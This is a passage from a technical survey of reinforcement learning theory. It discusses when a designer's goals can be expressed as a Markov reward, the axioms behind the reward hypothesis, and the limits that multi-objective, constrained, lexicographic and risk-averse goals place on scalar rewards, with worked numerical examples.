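Abel and colleagues also mention the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people's answers are inconsistent with maximising any expected value. Even so, they say the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, because Sutton meant it to organise thinking about goals and it led to many of the field's best-known results. They want researchers to abandon the other two dogmas, the focus on environments over agents and the view of learning as finding a solution. They ask only that researchers who use the reward hypothesis know what they give up by expressing a goal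 as a reward and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that biological goals break the hypothesis's conditions, though they do not dispute the hypothesis on its own terms. An organism's ultimate goal, they say, is to persist and replicate, and evolution produces many ways of doing so that no single scale can rank. Grass and grasshoppers, for instance, succeed in different niches. This seems a weak challenge to the hypothesis, which concerns the preferences behind one goal and so does not require a grasshopper to compare its way of life with that of grass.

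Their other argument is about the everyday goals that keep an organism alive, such as finding food and regulating temperature. They accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number. The difficulty comes from drives that act as limits. Suppose foraging brings in 10 units of food with a 10% risk of death, hiding brings in nothing and carries no risk, and the animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its overall risk at or below 5%. The best policy is to choose at random and forage half the time. A reward that subtracts c times the risk from the food makes foraging worth 10 − 0.1c and hiding worth 0. Always foraging is best if c is below 100, and always hiding is best if c is above 100. At 100, every mixture is equally good, so no value of c makes the half-and-half policy better than all the others.

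The argument is sound for goals of this form, but it is less clear how many animals have such goals. If the limit is a temperature at which the animal dies, an ordinary reward can represent this limit by ending the rewards at death. The problem arises only when the goal sets a limit on a probability or an average.

### What a goal language expresses and what it is useful for

Abel and Ho separate two questions about reward by borrowing the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. On their account, rewards belong to syntax, and their meaning comes from the preferences over policies that result when the agent adds up rewards over time and averages them over chance. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that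 produce the same preferences mean the same thing. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the meaning unchanged.

We can judge a goal language by which preferences it can express and, separately, by how useful it is for computation. Goals with nearly the same meaning can differ in usefulness. Someone who wants to eat out less could aim to cook at home more, which is easier to plan for because thinking of one dish is simpler than thinking of every restaurant to avoid. Markov rewards are useful because they work with dynamic programming. Abel and Ho suggest that the field has arguably chosen its rules for combining rewards to keep dynamic programming easy.

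As evidence against scalar reward, Hamidi and Deacon cite experiments in which agents made of several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward. The experiments compared how well the agents performed, so they don't show that a single reward could not have expressed the goal.

Abel and Ho compare a number of goal languages on both counts. The table gives some of their assessments.

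| Goal language | Expressive power compared with Markov reward | Supports dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional (tracks the whole range of possible returns) | same | yes |
| Average reward per step | greater | yes |
| Constrained (maximises one reward within limits on others) | greater | yes |
| Lexicographic (puts one objective strictly before another) | greater | no |
| Satisficing (aims for "good enough") | greater | unknown |

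Subramani and colleagues prove that average reward and discounted Markov reward can each express some rankings that the other cannot. For example, average reward cannot express a preference about how the agent starts, because an average over an endless run does not depend on anything that happens only in the first hundred steps.

Abel and Ho also overstate the earlier result on expressivity. They say it shows that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can pick out, but the original theorem shows this only for some environments. In an environment with one state and two actions, for instance, a reward can make either action best or make them equally good.

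*Three Dogmas* treated preferences as one language among others for describing goals. Abel and Ho now speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. If so, preferences could serve as a common standard for comparing goal languages, though Abel and Ho leave open which axioms those preferences should satisfy.

Subramani and colleagues make such a comparison for 17 goal languages, using policy orders as the standard. Some well-known alternatives to reward cannot express every order that a Markov reward can. A formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "eventually reach the exit", is either true or false of a given history. In an environment without chance, it can therefore sort deterministic policies into only two groups, while a Markov reward can sort them into three or more. Some languages can express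 everything that Markov rewards can and more, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimise in general. One of these explicitly ranks every policy, which for the ten-state example would mean ordering more than a million deterministic policies.

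## Which preferences a Markov reward can represent

Bowling and colleagues prove that a designer's preferences match some Markov reward if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four of them (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to show when choices under risk amount to maximising an expected value. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, which governs how preferences carry over from one step to the next.

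### Comparing lotteries over histories

In this framework, a step t is one observation and the agent's action, and a history is a finite sequence of steps. The expression t·h means the history h with t placed in front. The empty history, ε, has no steps.

Because the outcome of a policy usually depends on chance, the designer compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. A ≽ B means the designer likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ∼ B means the designer is indifferent between them. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B is a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. At this stage the designer has only a ranking of lotteries, without numerical values.

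Abel and Ho describe comparing policies' lotteries from some history length onwards as one natural way among several to rank policies. This rule can leave two policies unranked even when the designer can rank any two lotteries. Suppose a cautious policy earns 0 at every step, while an erratic one earns 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on, without discounting. The erratic policy's running total alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so neither policy stays ahead of the other.

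### Four axioms and a reward with a long memory

The four classical axioms are easiest to see with a choice between an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies this axiom, but someone who has no view on how they compare does not.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original snack and less money.
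- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Suppose one coin gives an apple on heads and another gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. A person who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, however the coins are weighted.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If apples are best and chocolate is worst, there must be some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, that is just as good as a banana for certain.

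Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining a person who prefers apples to bananas and must choose between them after a coin has been tossed but before the result is revealed. If the coin landed tails, the choice makes no difference. If it landed heads, the person gets the chosen fruit, so they should choose the apple.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when a utility function u represents them. A better lottery has a higher utility, and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its histories. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a version of the proof that a computer can check. Continuity lets us assign the utilities. For example, if we set u(apple) = 1 and u(chocolate) = 0, and a banana is as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, then u(banana) = 0.7. We can choose the zero point and the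 unit freely, as we can for temperature.

A utility function already gives the designer a reward. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for taking step t after history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The sum of these rewards along a history is the utility at the end minus the utility at the start. If u(ε) = 0, this sum is the utility of the history. The reward hypothesis therefore needs no further axiom if a reward may depend on the past in any way.

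However, computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened. For example, ten observations and four actions give 40 possible steps, and therefore 40¹⁰, or about ten quadrillion, histories of length ten. The four axioms allow the designer to give each history an unrelated utility, whereas a Markov reward is specified by only 40 numbers, one for each possible step.

### Temporal γ-indifference

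To get a Markov reward, the designer's preferences about the future must have a similar structure whatever step comes first. The axiom assigns each step t a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 and requires that, for all lotteries A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

In terms of utility, this is the same as

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Placing t before two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). The longer formula expresses this as an indifference between mixtures, so the axiom constrains preferences without assuming that utilities exist.

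Suppose A is a seaside holiday, B is a city break and t is a dull train journey. If γ(t) = 1, each mixture gives a 50% chance of each of its two outcomes. The first mixture gives either the seaside after the journey or the city without it, and the second gives either the city after the journey or the seaside without it. The traveller must be indifferent between the mixtures, which offer the same chances of the seaside, the city and the journey and differ only in which holiday the journey delays.

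If γ(t) = 0.5, the chances become two-thirds and one-third. If the seaside is worth 10, the city 4 and the journey −1, then after the journey the seaside is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and the city is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. A two-thirds chance of the delayed seaside and a one-third chance of the immediate city is worth (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 4 = 4. Swapping the holidays gives (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 10, which is also 4.

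### Deriving the reward

The axiom must hold for every pair of futures, including a history h and the empty history ε. Because the zero point of utility is a free choice, we can set u(ε) = 0. A step followed by nothing is just that step, so t·ε = t. Putting A = h and B = ε into the axiom and taking utilities gives

u(t·h)/(1 + γ(t)) + 0 = u(t)/(1 + γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1 + γ(t)).

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) and defining r(t) = u(t), we get

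u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The reward for a step is the utility of a history that contains only that step. Applying the equation repeatedly to a three-step history gives

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃),

which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The converse is also short. If utilities have this form, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h, and rearranging this equation for any two histories returns the axiom. This equivalence is the Markov Reward Theorem.

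The reward is unique except for its scale. Adding a constant to every reward could change the ranking of histories of different lengths, as it did in the maze.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the reward and the discounts from the designer's preferences. It sorts a list containing each step done once and each step done twice, and for each item it finds the break-even chance, at which the designer likes a gamble between the best and worst items exactly as much as the item itself. If doing a step once is worth 2 and doing it twice is worth 3.8, the recursion gives 3.8 = 2 + γ × 2, so the step's discount γ is 0.9. The number of sorting operations grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. But the algorithm assumes that the axioms hold and that the designer can identify break-even chances accurately.

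### A left shoe and a right shoe

Suppose a designer values putting on only the left shoe at 0, only the right shoe at 0, and both shoes at 1. The designer values a lottery at the expected value of its outcomes, so these preferences satisfy the four classical axioms.

Let L and R be the steps of putting on each shoe. The theorem requires r(L) = u(L) = 0 and r(R) = u(R) = 0. The pair is then worth

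u(L·R) = r(L) + γ(L)u(R) = 0 + γ(L) × 0 = 0,

whatever the value of γ(L). The designer wanted 1. Initially, adding a right shoe to nothing makes no difference, but after the left shoe it makes a difference of 1, and no factor can turn 0 into 1. Economists call goods like these complements.

The history-dependent reward avoids this difficulty because it gives 1 for putting on the right shoe after the left. It depends on only one fact from the history, what the agent is already wearing, so the designer can add that fact to the state.

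| Shoes already on | Step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Put on the left shoe | 0 |
| None | Put on the right shoe | 0 |
| Left | Put on the right shoe | 1 |
| Right | Put on the left shoe | 1 |

With γ = 1 at every step, either order now gives a total of 1. The reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markov.

Bowling and colleagues suggest that, with a small memory of this kind, a modified version of their theorem should cover many goals that would otherwise be non-Markov, though they do not prove this version. Abel and Ho mention recent work in which the agent remembers the running total of its past rewards, so that it can pursue goals like keeping its return within a certain range.

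The record can become large. Tracking which of 20 items the agent has collected means distinguishing 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If the value of a history depends on every detail of it, the record must contain the full history.

### More than one discount factor

The theorem allows a different discount for every step, while the usual MDP has only one. Even an ordinary game needs two discounts if nothing after the end should count, 0 for the final move and a nonzero value for the others. Steps of different lengths also need different discounts. If a robot's owner discounts by 0.99 per minute, a one-minute step has γ = 0.99, but a one-hour charging step has γ = 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55.

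*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that a single discount can rule out preferences that seem reasonable. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up.

Suppose that, from the high path, going down to the low path immediately is worth 70, and staying one more step first is worth 60. From the middle path, these options are worth 80 and 70. With γ = 0.9, the reward for a step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 along the high path and 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 along the middle path. Staying on a path forever is worth its step reward divided by 1 − γ, which is −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle path. The designer wanted 50 and 0, so both the values and their order are wrong. Pitis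 proves that the order is reversed for every fixed γ below 1.

Giving each path its own discount solves the problem. A step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and γ = 0.5. Staying forever is then worth 25 / (1 − 0.5) = 50, and delaying the descent by one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and γ = 0.875. Staying forever is then worth 0, and delaying the descent by one step is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70.

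Pitis derives such discounts from seven axioms, including the classical ones and a requirement that plans stay consistent over time. He allows a step to have a discount above 1 if the distant future eventually stops mattering. He also proves that an MDP with a fixed γ can still give the optimal policy its correct value, although it may give other policies the wrong values. In the cliff example, the agent correctly goes down at once. A single discount is therefore a smaller problem when the agent finds the optimal policy than when the designer has to compare imperfect ones.

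Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result from one intuitive condition, memorylessness. It says that the designer prefers A to B exactly when the designer prefers t·A to t·B. A common first step never changes the ranking of what follows. The functions u(h) and u(t·h) then represent the same preferences over futures. Since utility is unique apart from its zero point and unit, one must be a rescaled and shifted version of the other:

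u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0.

The multiplier m(t) acts as a discount but can exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness corresponds to their own axiom once they remove the upper limit on γ, although their statement also allows a multiplier of 0. A multiplier of 0 violates the strict form of memorylessness because it erases all later differences.

Memoryless preferences need not be additive. Suppose a rich starter is worth 3 and a salad 1, but the rich starter reduces the value of the main course to a fifth. If steak is worth 10 and pasta 9, the diner prefers steak after either starter. Yet the rich starter with steak is worth 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5, while the salad with pasta is worth 1 + 9 = 10, so combining the better starter with the better main course gives a worse meal.

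Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such cases by adding a stronger condition, additivity, which sets every multiplier to 1 and so makes utility a plain sum of rewards. A still stronger condition makes utility depend only on where a history starts and ends. This suits chess, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics, where the performance counts.

### Values that the designer will not compare

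Completeness is hard to satisfy when values seem incommensurable. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example. Suppose policy X scores 3 for justice and 1 for mercy, while policy Y scores 2 for each. A designer who refuses to trade one value against the other can still rank a policy that scores 3 for justice and 2 for mercy above both, but cannot rank X against Y.

This partial ranking is transitive and satisfies independence, so the designer can drop completeness and keep the other parts of the theory. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. However, no single reward can represent the partial ranking exactly.

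The designer can still get an acceptable policy by using a weighted sum of the two scores as the reward. If both weights are positive, no other policy scores higher on both values than the one that maximises this reward. However, the weights also express a trade-off that the designer never endorsed.

### Absolute priorities

Continuity fails if the designer gives one concern absolute priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Suppose a fatal accident is such an outcome, and a fast delivery is better than a slow one. Continuity requires some mixture of the fast delivery and the accident to be exactly as good as the slow delivery. No such mixture exists, because any chance of an accident makes the mixture worse than the slow delivery, and with no chance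 of one the mixture is simply the fast delivery, which is better.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence still have a utility without continuity, but it may be a list of numbers. We compare two lists as we order words in a dictionary, by looking at the first entry and using the next only to break a tie. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough when there is a single worst outcome. The accident has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. When we average over outcomes, the first entry becomes minus the probability of an accident, so the agent minimises that probability before considering anything else.

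A lexicographic MDP extends this to sequences of steps. In one example, an agent gives up a large reward when the route to it is riskier, but takes the large reward from another position where both routes are equally risky. If each entry is discounted, a finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as an ordinary MDP does, so the existence of such a policy doesn't depend on continuity.

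A scalar reward can include a very large penalty for accidents, but no finite penalty works in every possible environment. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra unit of reward and carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident. A penalty above 1,000 deters the agent, but if the risk is one in a million, the penalty must exceed a million. In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, however, a large enough penalty can usually make the agent choose the right policy. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in such cases.

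Goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. A delivery robot that put safety strictly first might never leave the depot if staying there were even slightly safer. Most people who say that safety comes first still cross a road to buy bread, which suggests that they accept trading some safety for convenience. Continuity, which rules out such strict priorities, therefore seems reasonable for many ordinary goals, although a designer may still want a strict priority for a few extreme outcomes.

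### Policies valued for their randomness

Independence implies that a random choice between two equally good actions is worth no more than either action. Many reinforcement learning algorithms depart from this by giving the agent a bonus for varying its choices. They often use a softmax (or Boltzmann) policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). A larger β concentrates the choice on the best actions. The bonus is 1/β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are.

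Suppose two actions are each worth 5 and β = 1. The agent chooses each half the time and receives an entropy bonus of about 0.69, so the state is worth about 5.69, whereas under the independence axiom it would be worth 5.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying independence only to randomness from outside the agent's policy. When the environment selects the outcome, the agent receives a lottery, and independence applies. If the agent makes the selection, however, it could have chosen differently, and Pitis argues that this freedom can have value.

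Because this restriction alone does not produce the entropy bonus, Pitis adds conditions on how the agent chooses. The relative probability of two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, and the probability of an action must depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Better actions must be more likely, and improving an action must never make the agent worse off. With at least three actions, these conditions lead uniquely to the softmax policy and its entropy bonus, though they leave β undetermined. Pitis acknowledges that the condition linking probability to lost value is strong and that the result depends heavily on it.

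The conditions are unconvincing when some actions are near-duplicates. If a language model has 11 equally good responses, and ten are paraphrases of one another, softmax gives the paraphrased answer a total probability of about 91%. The distinct answer gets 9%, merely because the list has only one wording of it.

Pitis's argument reconciles the bonus with expected utility, but the bonus is still not a Markov reward. It depends on the probabilities of actions the agent could have taken, so two policies that take the same action in the same state can receive different bonuses. This does not affect the goal if the designer uses the bonus only to help the agent explore during training. But if the designer values the agent's freedom to choose, a reward on states and actions cannot express that value by itself.

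A parent with one sweet and two children may have a different reason to value randomness. The parent could be indifferent about which child gets the sweet but prefer tossing a coin to choosing a child. One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that receiving the sweet after a fair toss differs from receiving it because the parent picked a favourite. The parent's preferences can then satisfy independence.

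*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) uses a similar approach for people who care about what would have happened under another decision. It shows that their preferences can satisfy all four classical axioms when the description of each outcome includes the alternatives, even if they appear to violate the axioms when it includes only what happened. One drawback is that the reward then depends on how someone made a decision or on events that never took place, which the agent's latest observation may not contain. Another is that if we could redescribe outcomes without limit, the axioms would rule out almost no preferences.

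### Tastes that depend on the past

The shoe example violated temporal γ-indifference because two items were useful only together. A person's tastes can also change with experience. Someone who rarely buys coffee may prefer a cheap cup and the money saved to an expensive cup, but may prefer the expensive cup after a month of drinking expensive coffee. Because past purchases reversed the person's ranking of the two options, no Markov reward on the current purchase alone can represent both preferences.

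The solution is again to add information to the state. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) identifies the smallest addition to the physical state that, under his assumptions, allows the preferences to be evaluated step by step. He treats two histories as equivalent if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both, and they remain equivalent after the same next step is added to each. Each group of equivalent histories becomes one state.

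The state must also be enough to predict the next state, so it may need to include more than the quantity tastes depend on. Suppose tastes depend on average spending over the past seven days. Two people with the same average today may have different averages tomorrow, even if both spend the same amount tomorrow, because they may have spent different amounts on the day that drops out of the average. The state must therefore include several daily amounts. If tastes depend instead on a fading average, which keeps 90% of yesterday's value and adds 10% of today's spending, the state needs only that average.

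Haskell's result covers problems with a fixed last period, and the reduced state may still be large. Because his method can combine the present with the future in ways other than a discounted sum, it restores a Bellman recursion for a wider class of preferences than the Markov Reward Theorem covers. It does not guarantee a Markov reward whose sum represents those preferences.

### Irrational behaviour and irrational goals

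Human irrationality often affects only how people pursue their goals. A chess player who blunders, for example, still wants to win. But what people want can also be inconsistent, even when they carry out their choices perfectly.

Bowling and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but on day 100 prefers $100 immediately to $110 the next day. With a constant daily discount γ, both decisions compare 100 with 110γ, so the person should wait both times if γ is above about 0.91 and take the earlier payment both times if it is below. More generally, under such a discount, no fixed utility over the payments can rank them one way in advance and the other way on the day.

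The example violates sequential consistency, Bowling and colleagues' condition that the ranking of two futures should not change when a possible past becomes the actual past. Independence implies this condition, which they think is much harder to reject than independence itself. They may be right about what a rational goal requires, but their theorem assumes that people can express all their goals rationally, so it cannot show that people's goals satisfy the axioms.

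The objection therefore applies to a person's goals as well as their behaviour if they still hold the conflicting preferences after thinking about them. A designer writing a reward for an automated savings manager would have to follow either the plan the saver made in advance or what the saver wants on day 100. Either choice might be sensible, but the designer would need a reason from outside the theorem.

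## Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Designers usually start with one environment and a task for it, not with preferences over every possible history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues prove that when the states, actions, transition rule and discount factor are fixed, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. Other researchers have found similar failures for goals that involve several objectives, risk, or what the agent is able to do. Adding memory to the state fixes some of these failures but not others.

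### Three definitions of a task

Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. Each policy in the set must earn a higher return than every policy outside it.
- A policy order, in which the designer may leave some policies unranked.
- A ranking of histories of a fixed length. An example is to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a subgoal within 20.

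"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers only deterministic policies and compares their returns from the starting state. It uses two standards for sets of acceptable policies. The strict standard requires all the acceptable policies to tie for the highest return. The loose standard lets their returns differ, provided each is higher than the return of every unacceptable policy.

### A different action in each state

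The main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and pressing either button moves the agent to the other room. The designer accepts red in room 1 and blue in room 2, or the reverse, but not the same colour in both.

With γ = 0.5, the discounted visits to room 1 add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and those to room 2 add up to 2/3. The value of pressing red and then blue is therefore

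V(red, blue) = 4/3 R(1, red) + 2/3 R(2, blue).

The other three policies have values of the same form. If we add the values of the two acceptable policies, each of the four rewards appears once, with its usual weight. The same is true of the two unacceptable policies, so

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue).

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express the task, even by the loose standard. If the acceptable policies tie for best, the unacceptable ones must tie with them. Abel and colleagues show that choosing a different discount factor or transition rule does not remove this limit.

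If the designer rejects only the policy of choosing blue in both rooms, a reward can meet the loose standard but not the strict one. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue meets the loose standard, since it gives the three acceptable policies values of 2, 4/3 and 2/3, and the unacceptable one 0. No reward meets the strict standard, because by the equation above, any reward that gives the three acceptable policies equal value also gives the fourth that value.

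In a summary of their work, Abel and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a more familiar task, in which a robot must go all the way around an obstacle, clockwise or counterclockwise. If both policies are optimal, both directions are optimal in every square of the loop, so a robot that steps back and forth between two squares forever earns just as much reward.

Another example is a robot on a grid that must "always move in the same direction", where going left, right, up or down are all acceptable. If the robot may start anywhere, a reward that makes these four policies optimal makes every direction optimal in every square, and so makes every policy optimal. With one known starting square and moves that never fail, the designer can get the robot to travel in a straight line by rewarding each step directly away from the start. This reward still doesn't formally express the task, because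 it cannot distinguish a policy that always goes left from one that would turn right in a square the robot never visits.

Bowling and colleagues reply that policies differing only in unvisited squares produce identical histories, so there are no grounds for preferring one to the other. They accept that the two-button task is a real failure and trace it to the axiom of temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, a first step can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it. The two-button task violates the axiom because the designer prefers blue after red and red after blue.

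The designer can solve this problem by adding the last button pressed to the state and giving +1 whenever the agent presses a button of a different colour. For the robot circling the obstacle, the state needs the direction of its last move. Abel and colleagues deliberately excluded such changes by treating the state as given, and they were also wary of rewards that depend on the whole history. The solution is compatible with their theorem because a Markov reward can express the task only on the slightly larger state.

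### Testing whether a task can be expressed

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards:

V^π = Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a).

Here ρ_π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, like the 4/3 and 2/3 in the button example. The environment determines these weights, so only the rewards are unknown. Each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the rewards:

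V(acceptable) ≥ V(unacceptable) + ε.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the rewards that maximise the margin ε. The rewards must be bounded above and below, because otherwise scaling them all up would increase any positive margin without limit. If the largest margin is positive, those rewards express the task. In the button example, adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the margin cannot be positive.

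For a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to compare each one only with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. This is enough because any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the task description, although the description of a complete policy order may be very long. If the designer may use only a fixed list of reward values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

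Abel and colleagues applied the test to random tasks in small environments, usually with four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and two acceptable policies. They varied features such as the number of states or the randomness of the transitions, and drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. Expressible tasks became rarer as the acceptable policies became more numerous or less alike. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside contrived examples, but not how often designers will meet them, because a designer's acceptable policies usually share a purpose that randomly drawn policies lack.

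A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose the agent starts in the left or right room with equal probability, and its task is to take action A in the left room and B in the right. In one environment, A keeps the agent where it is and B moves it to the other room. An agent that does the task ends up staying in the left room, so the designer can reward being in that room. In a second environment, the effects are reversed, and the designer must reward being in the right room. No reward that depends only on the room works in both environments.

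This proof covers only rewards on states. In the example, a designer who can reward actions could give +1 for A on the left and +1 for B on the right, and this reward works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for rewards on actions but do not prove it.

### Combining several objectives

Designers often have several objectives, each with its own reward, and a rule for combining them into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards.

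Suppose a robot makes coffee for one of two flatmates each morning, and the designer wants the worse-off flatmate to do as well as possible. If each coffee is worth 1 to the flatmate who gets it and γ = 0.9, always serving the first flatmate gives the two of them returns of 10 and 0, and always serving the second reverses these. Tossing a coin every morning gives each an expected return of 5, the best outcome by the designer's rule. But under any Markov reward on these two actions, the value of the coin-tossing policy is the average of the other two policies' values, so it cannot exceed both.

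Skalse and Abate show that three other rules also fail, except in trivial cases:

- giving one objective strict priority over another;
- counting how many objectives reach a threshold;
- maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

An example of a trivial case is a threshold that every policy reaches.

Under the theorem's demanding standard, the reward must rank all policies correctly, including randomised ones. If we consider only the finitely many deterministic policies, a large enough weight on the first objective reproduces strict priority exactly. Randomised policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts on the first objective, so no finite weight is always large enough. Skalse and Abate defend this standard because, as Subramani and colleagues also argue, training often fails to find the best policy. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer would lose by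 using the nearest weighted sum.

One alternative is to keep the objectives separate. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study comparisons between two histories, such as a fast drive and a safe one, in which people may answer that the two are incomparable. Current methods often discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of a conflict between objectives and infer a reward with several components.

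Their method requires the number of objectives to be specified in advance. They also prove that no model meeting their basic requirements makes the fitting problem convex, so a learning algorithm can get stuck on a poor solution. Even a perfect fit generally leaves a set of policies in which improving one objective means giving up some of another, and someone still has to choose among them.

### Limits on an average

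In a constrained MDP, the agent must maximise one expected return while keeping another within a limit. The foraging animal that had to keep its overall risk of death at or below 5% faced such a problem. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence, the axiom that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one should not change which is better.

In an example like theirs, with invented numbers, a factory must keep its expected emissions at or below a limit and, within that limit, maximize its expected profit. Shutting down earns nothing and leaves emissions 4 units below the limit.

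| Plan | Expected profit | Expected emissions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run steadily | 1 | 2 below the limit | yes |
| Run fast | 10 | 2 above the limit | no |
| Even chance of running steadily or shutting down | 0.5 | 3 below the limit | yes |
| Even chance of running fast or shutting down | 5 | 1 below the limit | yes |

Running steadily is better than running fast, because running fast breaks the limit. But if each plan has a 50% chance of being replaced by shutting down, running fast is better.

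Adding memory to the state does not help, because the limit is on average emissions, which depend on the probabilities of histories that may never occur. A factory that chose "run fast" at random emits as much as one that was certain to run fast. If the regulator instead caps each year's actual emissions, the designer can add the running total to the state and penalise any step that takes it over the cap. The designer therefore needs to know whether a limit applies to every run or only to the average over runs.

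Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their definition of a goal, so their theorem does not always cover them. A designer who has to keep an average within a limit still needs a method for doing so, and Skalse and Abate point out that such learning algorithms already exist.

### Aversion to risk

A designer may prefer a policy that always earns a return of 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the second has the higher expected return, 5.5. Economists usually model this preference with a utility function that rises more slowly as the return grows. If utility is the square root of the return, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

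Taking the square root of each reward does not have this effect over several steps. A single reward of 4 would count as 2, while four rewards of 1 would count as 4 before discounting, so the agent would favour several small rewards over one large reward with the same total. Skalse and Abate prove that no other Markov reward has this effect either. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same way, their returns can differ only in unit and zero point, whereas taking the square root of a return changes more than these.

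Environments shaped like a tree, where each final state can be reached by only one route, are an exception. In these, the designer can attach any utility to each ending. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may produce different behaviour in other environments.

Adding the total earned so far to the state also solves the problem, at least without discounting. The designer sets each reward to the increase in the square root of the total, so the rewards add up to the square root of the final total. For example, an agent that has 4 and gains 5 receives √9 − √4 = 1. The drawback is that the state must distinguish every possible total.

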